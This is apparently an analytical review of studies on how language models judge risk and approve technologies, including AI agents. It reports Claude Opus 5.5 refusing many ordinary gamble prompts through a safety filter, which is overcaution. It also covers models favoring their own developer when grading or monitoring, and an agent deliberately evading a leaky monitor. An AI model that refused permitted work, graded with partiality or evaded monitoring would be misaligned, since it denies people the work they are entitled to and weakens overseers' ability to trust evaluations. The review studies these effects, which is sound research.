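Social acceptance may raise the threshold for tolerable risk if the people at risk have agreed to bear it. Acceptance can also be a sign that a technology has had years of scrutiny from inspectors, courts and incident-reporting systems, which makes a clean record more informative. Suppose two systems each have 10,000 uses and no reported failures. If operators report every failure of the first, its estimated failure rate is 0.01%. If they report only one in ten failures of the second, its estimated rate is about 0.1%, right at the threshold.

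The public seems to give institutions some weight when judging risk. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier research and reports that trust in self-driving cars and in their regulators strongly influences how risky people think the cars are. Trust in regulators is useful evidence about risk only if the regulators find and correct failures.

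People may also accept a harm only because they have gotten used to it. Participants in the 2013 study gave smoking one of the highest risk ratings but, on average, asked for little or no improvement. Consent could explain this, since they also rated smoking as one of the most voluntary risks. Consent explains handguns less well, because people who get shot usually haven't agreed to the risk. A model that treated "widely accepted" as "safe enough" would apply the same tolerance of harm to decisions about pumps and dams.

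### Models that copy people's choices

*Mimicry Without Understanding* (Yechiam and Tarabeih, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that models adopt human preferences. Yechiam and Tarabeih told two older models, GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5-72B, about two invented currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas. The prompt added that people preferred one of them, for example by choosing 11 Tenits over 12 Tanas. The models then chose between a sure payment and a lottery that paid 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas with equal probability.

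When the sure payment was 10, the same as the lottery was worth, 37.5% of the runs took it in the popular currency but not in the other one. That share fell to 17% when the sure payment was only 5, so the models followed people's tastes less often when doing so meant giving up more value.

In a second version, people had chosen 12 Tenits over 11 Tanas. This choice doesn't show which currency they like, since anyone would take the larger amount. The models still favored the chosen currency about as strongly as before, and GPT-4o treated the choice as a sign of preference in every reply. A model could misread the acceptance of a technology in the same way, for example by assuming that people consider a dam's old control system safe when they put up with it because replacing it is expensive.

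Yechiam and Tarabeih also told the models about a fictional experiment in which people either avoided losses or pursued gains, then offered them the same bets. They measured the weight each model gave a loss relative to an equal gain. For Qwen, this ratio was 1.74 after reading about loss-averse people and 0.94 after reading about gain-seekers. GPT-4o's ratio moved in the same direction, but less. Changing the number of participants from 43 to 10,583 made almost no difference, although the larger experiment would be much better evidence of how people behave.

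Scientific descriptions of a bias had a similar effect. GPT-4o normally weighted losses 1.09 times as heavily as gains, but 1.79 times after reading the abstract of a paper that reported strong loss aversion. If that carried over to the running example, the approval threshold would fall from about 0.092% to 0.056%. However, the prompt included an instruction to answer using only the information provided, which GPT-4o may simply have been following. The fictional experiment didn't have this problem. In a follow-up where GPT-4o considered all the bets together, the description of people's behavior affected its choices only where copying them cost nothing.

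These were real choices with stated payoffs, so they are more relevant to approval than questionnaires, but none involved a system that could hurt someone. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* is closer, though past approvals there clearly swayed DeepSeek V4.1 Flash but not Claude Opus 5.5. Past cases can also indicate what policy an organization wants, in which case following them may be right.

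### Preference for the established option

Status quo bias is a preference for leaving things as they are even when a change would be better. The economists William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser demonstrated it in experiments with 486 students, using scenarios that included budgets, investments and college jobs (*The Influence of Prior Discourse on Conversational Agent-Driven Decision-Making*, 2025).

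Models can reproduce this bias when asked to. In *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents* (2026), GPT agents prompted to behave like humans favored the status quo much as people did. Agents prompted to act with biases exaggerated the effect. This shows that the models have learned about the bias, but not that they would favor an existing system when a hospital asks for their own recommendation.

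Status quo bias can favor "hold" for a pump that is not yet in use and "approve" for an identical pump that is already running. Omission bias, a related tendency, judges harm from acting more harshly than equal harm from doing nothing. It would also favor "hold" for the unused pump, because the harm to patients who go without a good pump comes from inaction. *CogBias* (2026) describes both biases as relevant whenever models weigh acting against not acting, including in healthcare recommendations, and suggests testing them with scenarios about switching costs.

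Switching systems can mean retraining nurses or shutting down the dam's gates for a week. A preference for the existing system is a bias only if it is stronger than such drawbacks justify.

### Opinions about technologies

Researchers have built large collections of human risk ratings that could serve as a comparison for models. *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception* (2024) introduces one covering 1,004 sources of risk, including vaccination and nuclear energy. The study predicts such ratings from embeddings, the lists of numbers that language software uses to represent the meaning of words. If embeddings contain enough information to predict what people fear, a model has enough to imitate those fears, though it may not act on them.

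*Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) comes closer to connecting risk ratings with choices by testing whether the same patterns of internal activity affect both. The researchers derived patterns linked to risky choices, then added them to the small open model Gemma-2-9B while it rated the risk of real-world events from 1 to 7. A rating still has no benefit, loss or threshold attached, so we can't tell from a score of 6 for nuclear power whether the model would approve a particular reactor.

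Someone who relied on models' risk ratings could underestimate the caution the models show in other answers. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models were extremely cautious about every kind of risk when asked about taking it, but often rated the same risks as less worrying than people did. Both sets of answers came from questionnaires, though, which are weak evidence of behavior.

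Probability estimates are more useful, because an approval decision needs them. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), models' probability estimates were within 6% of human experts' on average. But models sometimes estimated that AI would help attackers less with a harder task than with an easier one, while the experts' risk estimates rose steadily with difficulty. Agreement with experts may partly reflect the models' training data. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) suspects that models' estimates of AI risk echo published polls.

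None of these studies compares a model's ratings of nuclear power, vaccines, gene editing or self-driving cars with its decisions to approve them given equal evidence. So they can't show whether a model's opinion of a technology lowers or raises its standard for approving it.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

A test could vary both familiarity and social acceptance by describing the same system as familiar or new, and as accepted or contested. The invented approval rates below show why all four combinations are necessary.

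| | Accepted | Contested |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 80% | 70% |
| New | 75% | 50% |

Comparing only a familiar, accepted system with a new, contested one would show a 30-point gap in approval but not explain it. The full table suggests that the model is reacting mainly to the combination of newness and lack of acceptance, since newness lowers approval by just 5 points when people accept the system but by 20 when they don't.

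All four versions need the same track record, but twenty years of use can reveal corrosion that two busy years would miss, even if both records cover 10,000 uses. The researchers could avoid this problem by choosing a software fault that doesn't depend on age. They should also use a fictional technology, because a model told that a nuclear reactor has a clean record may combine that with what it knows about Chernobyl.

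The dispute in the contested versions shouldn't be about safety, because a safety dispute would itself be evidence of a problem. Residents could object to who owns the gate software, for example. Every version of the prompt should also state whether the people at risk have consented and how operators report failures, so that the model can't infer either from the word "accepted."

Each version should then appear with several track records, including 100 uses with no failures, 10,000 uses with no failures and 10,000 uses with 20 failures. If a model's answers depend on the evidence, they will change with the track record but not with the labels. Half of the prompts could describe the system as already running and state the switching costs, so that status quo bias can be measured separately.

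Finally, the model should estimate the failure rate before deciding. If its estimate is lower for the familiar system despite the equal records, familiarity has lowered the perceived risk. If the estimates match but the approvals differ, the model may be applying a different risk threshold or requiring more evidence for the unfamiliar system. Longer records for both systems would help distinguish these explanations, since a gap caused by requiring more evidence should shrink as the records grow.

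## Whether AI deployment is judged by a different standard

The company that wants an AI agent to work on its live servers is asking one AI system to judge another. The model it asks might be too lenient, because its training data contains a lot of enthusiasm for AI or because it favors its own developer's products. It might instead be too strict, because developers train models to accept human oversight and because people have written so much about AI disasters. Researchers have found signs of both, but they have mostly studied decisions other than approving a system. Three decisions are easy to confuse:

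- **Recommending AI.** A model suggests AI to someone as an investment, a career or a tool. The question is usually about benefits, and nobody mentions what could fail.
- **Gambling with its own resources.** A model chooses between a sure and an uncertain amount of something for itself, such as computing power.
- **Approving an AI system for others.** A model decides whether a system is safe enough when other people would bear the harm. This is the decision about the server agent.

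A model could be enthusiastic about AI careers, timid about its own computing power and neutral about the server agent without contradicting itself.

### Recommending AI

The clearest evidence of leniency is in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* by Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), who asked 11 models for five ranked recommendations in response to each of 100 questions about investments, studies, careers and startups. AI appeared in 75% of the lists, usually in first place, with an average position of 1.23 when it was included. Nearly every list about studies or startups included it, compared with 61% of career lists and 41% of investment lists. These results may not reflect bias, since recommending AI may be good advice and nobody knows how often an ideal list would include it.

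Salaries are a better test because the right answers are known. The researchers took wage records for 1,002 AI jobs and 1,002 other jobs, matched by occupation, industry, state and other details. On average, the models overestimated pay by 11.0% for the AI jobs and 3.5% for the others. The researchers then swapped the job titles within 495 matched pairs and kept the other details the same. An AI title raised the predicted salary by 10.2%, although the AI jobs in these pairs paid only 2.7% more.

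A general enthusiasm for technology could explain that result, so Trabelsi and colleagues also compared AI degree programs with similar programs in neighboring fields such as cybersecurity. Models overestimated the number of degrees and other credentials by about 28% more for the AI programs than for the others. This figure is less reliable than the salary figure because about a third of the annual records showed no awards, and the researchers had to add one to every count to calculate a ratio. But all 11 models erred in AI's favor on both salaries and credentials.

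Even if this optimism carried over to approval decisions, its effect might be small. If a model overestimated the benefit of the server agent by 10% and got everything else right, the approval threshold would rise from 0.1% to 0.11%, and the monitor would have to catch 78% of failures instead of 80%. With a 28% overestimate, it would have to catch 74%. Both changes are small compared with the uncertainty in the running example, where the catch rate could be anywhere from 60% to 95%. Underestimating the agent's failure rate would add to the error, but none of these tests covered failures.

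### Trust in algorithms, in words and in bets

Models' stated opinions about algorithms can contradict their choices. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (Bo, Mok and Anderson, 2026) first asked eight models to rate, from 1 to 100, how much they trusted a human expert and an algorithm with each of 27 tasks. Every model trusted the experts more on average, by 5 to 31 points, and five of the eight did so on every task. Calling the algorithm an "LLM agent" lowered its ratings further.

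The models then saw ten past predictions from an expert and ten from an algorithm, along with the outcomes. One predictor had been right 90% of the time and the other 50%. The models had to bet $100 on which would do better next. Each predictor was the stronger in half the trials, so a perfect bettor would have chosen the algorithm half the time. The models chose it in about 70% of trials when the task was to predict students' performance or whether offenders would reoffend. For heart disease, they chose the algorithm in 53% of trials and the expert in 35%, and expressed no preference in the rest. In all six tasks, five models were significantly better at picking the stronger predictor when it was the algorithm.

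Ten predictions are not many, but they should usually have been enough to show which predictor was better. The formula used to estimate a failure rate from a track record gives an estimated accuracy of 83% for a predictor with nine right answers out of ten and 50% for one with five. Betting on the weaker algorithm makes sense only if the model already had strong reasons to think that algorithms predict better.

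The bets are closer to an approval decision than the ratings are, because the model has to act on a record. A company that asked one of these models how much it trusted AI agents would have expected it to judge them strictly, when in practice it might have been lenient. However, the results come from mid-2024 models, such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Sonnet, and the contradiction between ratings and bets was stronger in the smaller models. The penalty for a wrong bet was also the same whichever predictor the model had backed, so the experiment doesn't show how much risk the models would accept from an algorithm that could hurt someone.

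### Gambling with the model's own resources

The evidence that AI deployment is judged more strictly comes mainly from the seven AI vignettes in the benchmark by Mikaelson and colleagues. These offer the same kind of even-odds choice as the vignettes about crops and pensions. Claude Opus 5 moved furthest toward caution in four of the seven AI vignettes.

| What is at stake for the model | Good outcome | Bad outcome | Average |
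|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy (decisions without human review, per 100) | 80 | 10 | 45 |
| Influence (users per month) | 50 million | 2 million | 26 million |
| Energy (megawatt-hours per day) | 150 | 40 | 95 |
| Computing speed (teraflops) | 200 | 30 | 115 |

All of these would give the model more power or resources. The other three AI vignettes are about users' satisfaction, the accuracy of the model's answers and the share of tasks it completes, which are closer to measures of how well the model serves people.

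In one published reply, Opus 5 chose a certain 14 independent decisions per 100 over a gamble averaging 45. It wrote that it didn't value independence for its own sake, that human review catches errors it can't detect itself, and that it should earn more freedom through a track record and not "on a coin flip." In the same vignette, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash chose the gamble over a certain 34, and the only reason they gave was that 45 is more than 34.

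Whether Opus 5 was being cautious depends on whether autonomy is worth having. The benchmark treats more autonomy as better, just as it treats more grain as better. If extra autonomy has no value for the people the model serves, giving up 31 expected decisions is no loss, and "risk-averse" is the wrong description. A simple dislike of autonomy doesn't fit the result either. A model that wanted as little autonomy as possible would take a sure 14 but would gamble rather than accept a sure 60, because the gamble averages less than 60. That pattern would have looked neutral on the benchmark. Opus 5's score implies that it mostly chose the sure amount at both ends of the range, as if it were following a rule against gambling for power.

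The prompt also contains a reason for caution unrelated to the model's attitude to AI. In the bad outcome, "errors in the framework trigger a safety review," and Opus 5 took this as a sign that the whole framework was unreliable, as a hospital administrator might if errors in a pump triggered a review.

Opus 5 was much less cautious about computing power when the gamble was more abstract. When its tokens determined how many extra GPU cores it would receive, it switched to the sure amount only about half a token earlier on a gamble worth 10 tokens, which was still close to its usual behavior with bare numbers. GPT-5.6 didn't change. When the tokens had no use, Opus 5 was most cautious with a person's tokens, less cautious with its own and least cautious with another AI's. Caution about its own power therefore doesn't imply that it would be strict with the company's server agent.

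### Opus 5.5's refusals

Claude Opus 5.5's refusals are poor evidence that it judges AI by a special standard, even though it refused to answer 70% of the prompts in the AI vignettes and 33% of those about human affairs. In the autonomy vignette, it refused 45% of the time on average, but 89% of the time when the prompt described the gamble first and 1% when it described the sure option first. No view about AI autonomy would explain that difference.

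Opus 5.5 also refused up to a third of the prompts for some bare gambles unrelated to AI. Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 refused none of about 36,000 similar prompts. According to Mikaelson and colleagues, the refusals came from a safety filter that gives no reason, so they may not reflect a decision by the model about risk.

Leaving out the refusals doesn't solve the problem, because it unbalances the order of the options. The benchmark presents each option first equally often to cancel out any effect of order. If Opus 5.5 refuses 89% of the prompts that put the sure option second and 1% of those that put it first, 90% of the remaining answers come from prompts that put it first. A refusal is also different from a decision to "hold." If the company's procedure treats a missing answer as a "hold," the order of the options could determine whether its agent goes live.

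### Whether a 10% risk of catastrophe justifies a stricter threshold

A model might also be strict about AI because it considers AI dangerous. Kauk asked 241 models from 33 developers for the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The models' median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of their answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%. Human experts disagreed far more. Among 1,321 AI researchers, the median was 5%, but the middle 90% of answers stretched from 0% to 70%.

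The agreement among models is much weaker evidence than agreement among 241 separate opinions would be, because the models probably learned from many of the same texts, and 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, forecasters or experts. More expensive models gave higher estimates, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. That could reflect a better understanding of what AI can do, but Kauk notes that price is an imperfect measure of capability. Letting models reason for longer barely changed their estimates.

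Even if 10% were exactly right, it wouldn't say how strict to be with one server agent. Let q be the amount by which a single use of the agent raises the probability of a global catastrophe, and C the loss from that catastrophe. Approving the agent is then worthwhile when

(1 − p)B − pL − qC > 0,

or

p < (B − qC)/(B + L).

With a benefit of 1 unit and an ordinary loss of 999, the threshold falls from 0.1% to 0.05% if qC is half a unit. If qC is 1 unit or more, no failure rate is low enough.

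The models' 10% covers all future AI, so it is not an estimate of q. If it were spread evenly over a trillion uses of AI, each use would add a risk of one in 10 trillion. The threshold would then halve if a catastrophe were as bad as 5 billion ordinary server failures, and many people would consider human extinction far worse than that. If a catastrophe were as bad as 10 billion failures, the same reasoning would rule out any use of AI worth no more than 1 unit, including a spelling check. A model that holds back the server agent on these grounds therefore needs a reason to think the agent adds more risk than a spelling checker.

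It may have one. The models named loss of control over AI as the most likely cause in 88% of answers, and an agent with access to live servers and a leaky monitor is closer to that danger than a spelling checker is. The agent could also cause failures that the monitor's tests didn't cover. Suppose the monitor catches 85% of accidental failures, which leaves a failure rate of 0.075%, safely below the threshold. If a share f of the failures are deliberate and always get past the monitor, the remaining rate is

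0.5% × [0.15(1 − f) + f].

This reaches 0.1% when f is about 6%, so the agent would no longer be worth approving if one failure in 17 were a deliberate evasion. A dosing pump doesn't look for gaps in its limiter, so the possibility of deliberate evasion is a legitimate reason to demand more evidence about the server agent than about an otherwise identical pump. The same reason applies equally to an AI system that sets position limits for traders, because it concerns how the system can fail rather than the field it works in.

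### Approving an AI system for others

There is little direct evidence on whether models judge AI deployment by a different standard. The benchmark's closest scenario is about schools, where the risky option is to switch from classroom teaching to AI-driven lessons, with uncertain effects on test scores. In this scenario, as in most of the others, GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.8 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Sonnet 5 stayed close to their number-only baselines. That suggests they applied no special standard to AI, but AI was always the risky option, so a model that favored AI and was averse to risk might also end up near neutral because of these offsetting preferences. Making the AI lessons the sure option in half of the prompts would separate the effect of AI from the effect of risk.

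Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had models run companies racing to develop AI. In each round, a company chooses safe development, which moves it one step forward, or unsafe development, which moves it one and a half steps. The company that gets furthest wins 100 points, but its chance of then losing everything rises with its share of unsafe rounds. The seven models tested had no common policy, and some changed their actions when the researchers described the same game differently.

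An unsafe move in this game isn't clear evidence of a lax standard. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds, the opponent always plays safe, and a company that plays unsafe every round has a 90% chance of losing everything if it wins. The company's expected payoff is 59 points if it always plays safe, about 99 if it plays unsafe once, and only 12 if it plays unsafe every round, so one unsafe round is well worth the risk. The loss also falls only on the company that took the risk, whereas the server agent could harm customers who never agreed to the risk. Some of the models' moves may also have been mistakes, because models that could recite the rules sometimes lost track of the state of the race or miscalculated the payoffs.

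Researchers already use models to review real arguments that a system is safe. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) describes prompts that ask models to review these safety cases, including one for the self-driving system Baidu Apollo, and rate them from 1 (perfect) to 5 (totally flawed). Such a rating resembles an approval decision more than any gamble does, but a score of 2 doesn't specify what chance of a crash the model would accept.

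Models can differ widely in how strictly they judge AI. *aipsy-judge* (2026) compares three models that check whether chatbots treat users safely. Claude flagged a failure in 31% of the conversation turns that involved a crisis, and Gemini did so in 10%. For unsafe advice, the figures were 15% and 1.5%. A developer that relied on Gemini alone would have thought its chatbot much safer than Claude's results suggested. Because the judges reviewed only AI, these results don't show whether any of them is stricter or more lenient with AI than with medicine, infrastructure or finance.

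### Whether models favor their own developer

A model that treats AI in general fairly could still favor systems from the company that made it. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, had 21 models from seven companies discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. They then measured how much more favorably each company's models discussed its own stories, after adjusting for the story, the model and the wording of the question. On a scale where 1 is the greatest possible favoritism and 0 is none, the results were:

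| Developer | Favoritism |
|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 |
| Alibaba, Meta and Google | No clear effect |

At each of the four companies with a clear effect, the newest models showed the least favoritism. This might be real progress, or the newer models might be better at recognizing a test.

Similar favoritism appears in advice and grading. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models how likely the AI bubble was to burst, and mentioned that the user might invest in a particular AI company. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic. GPT models showed no such bias, and Gemini leaned slightly against Google. In another test, coding agents picked the best of four answers to each question, all written by one model but randomly labeled as the work of different models. An unbiased grader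 would choose each label 25% of the time. On a set of mathematical proofs, Claude Code chose the answer labeled Claude Opus 3 in 37% of cases and the one labeled GPT-4o in 26%. OpenAI's agent, Codex, favored the GPT-4o label on ordinary questions but not on proofs.

Other studies find no favoritism when models act as judges. In *SafePro* (2026), three models rated the safety of agents' responses, and none rated itself as safer than the others. Finke and Casper also found no favoritism among the models that scored discussions in their study, but they point out that the judges weren't told which company had made the model they were scoring. This may largely explain the conflict with the grading test, where labels named the supposed author of every answer.

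Hiding the model's name may not be enough to prevent favoritism, though. In the chatbot study, Gemini gave its own replies an average score of 4.14, while Claude and GPT-5 gave the same replies 3.16. Part of this gap probably reflects Gemini's general leniency, so a fair measure of favoritism would subtract the gap between Gemini's scores and the other judges' scores on other models' replies. Any remaining difference could come from blind spots that make Gemini miss its own mistakes, rather than from a preference for its own replies.

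Studies that find no bias may also be too small to detect it. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) reports that no judge favored its own developer's models, but the test used 184 messages and could reliably detect a bias only if the judges were lenient on about 19% or more of the messages from Claude models. A much smaller bias would matter for the server agent. Suppose the company's monitor is a language model that catches 85% of failures by other developers' agents. If it lets through one in ten of the failures it would otherwise catch in agents from its own developer, it catches only 76.5% of those agents' failures. That is below the 80% break-even point, so the company should approve a rival's agent and hold back an equally reliable one from the monitor's developer. Betley and colleagues warn that such biases could undermine monitoring and safety evaluations,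 although the ones they measured were often small and didn't involve high-stakes decisions.

A model's favoritism may come partly from what it is told about itself. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that models preferred whichever company matched the identity in their instructions. When told they were "Kingo," an invented model, they preferred its invented developer, Ramp AI. If the same happens in approval decisions, a company could detect it by asking the judge about the same agent twice and changing only the judge's assigned identity.

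Asking the judge whether it is biased is unlikely to work as well. *Advising or Convincing?* (Pradhan, Fore and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 220 contested questions, some of them about how much authority people should give AI on matters of knowledge. All six could argue either side convincingly on request. But when users said which way they were leaning, the models criticized that position one-sidedly 46% of the time if it conflicted with their own and 16% of the time if it didn't. In 85% of their critical replies, the models didn't disclose that they had a view. A balanced list of arguments for and against the server agent therefore doesn't show that the model's recommendation is neutral.

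A direct test would give a model the same server agent, test record and monitor each time, and vary only whether the agent is attributed to the model's own developer, a rival or an invented company. Another version would replace the AI agent with an ordinary automated script. It would have to state that all failures are accidental and that the monitor catches the same share of them in both cases. Otherwise the model could reasonably be stricter with the agent, because a script can't learn to avoid the monitor.
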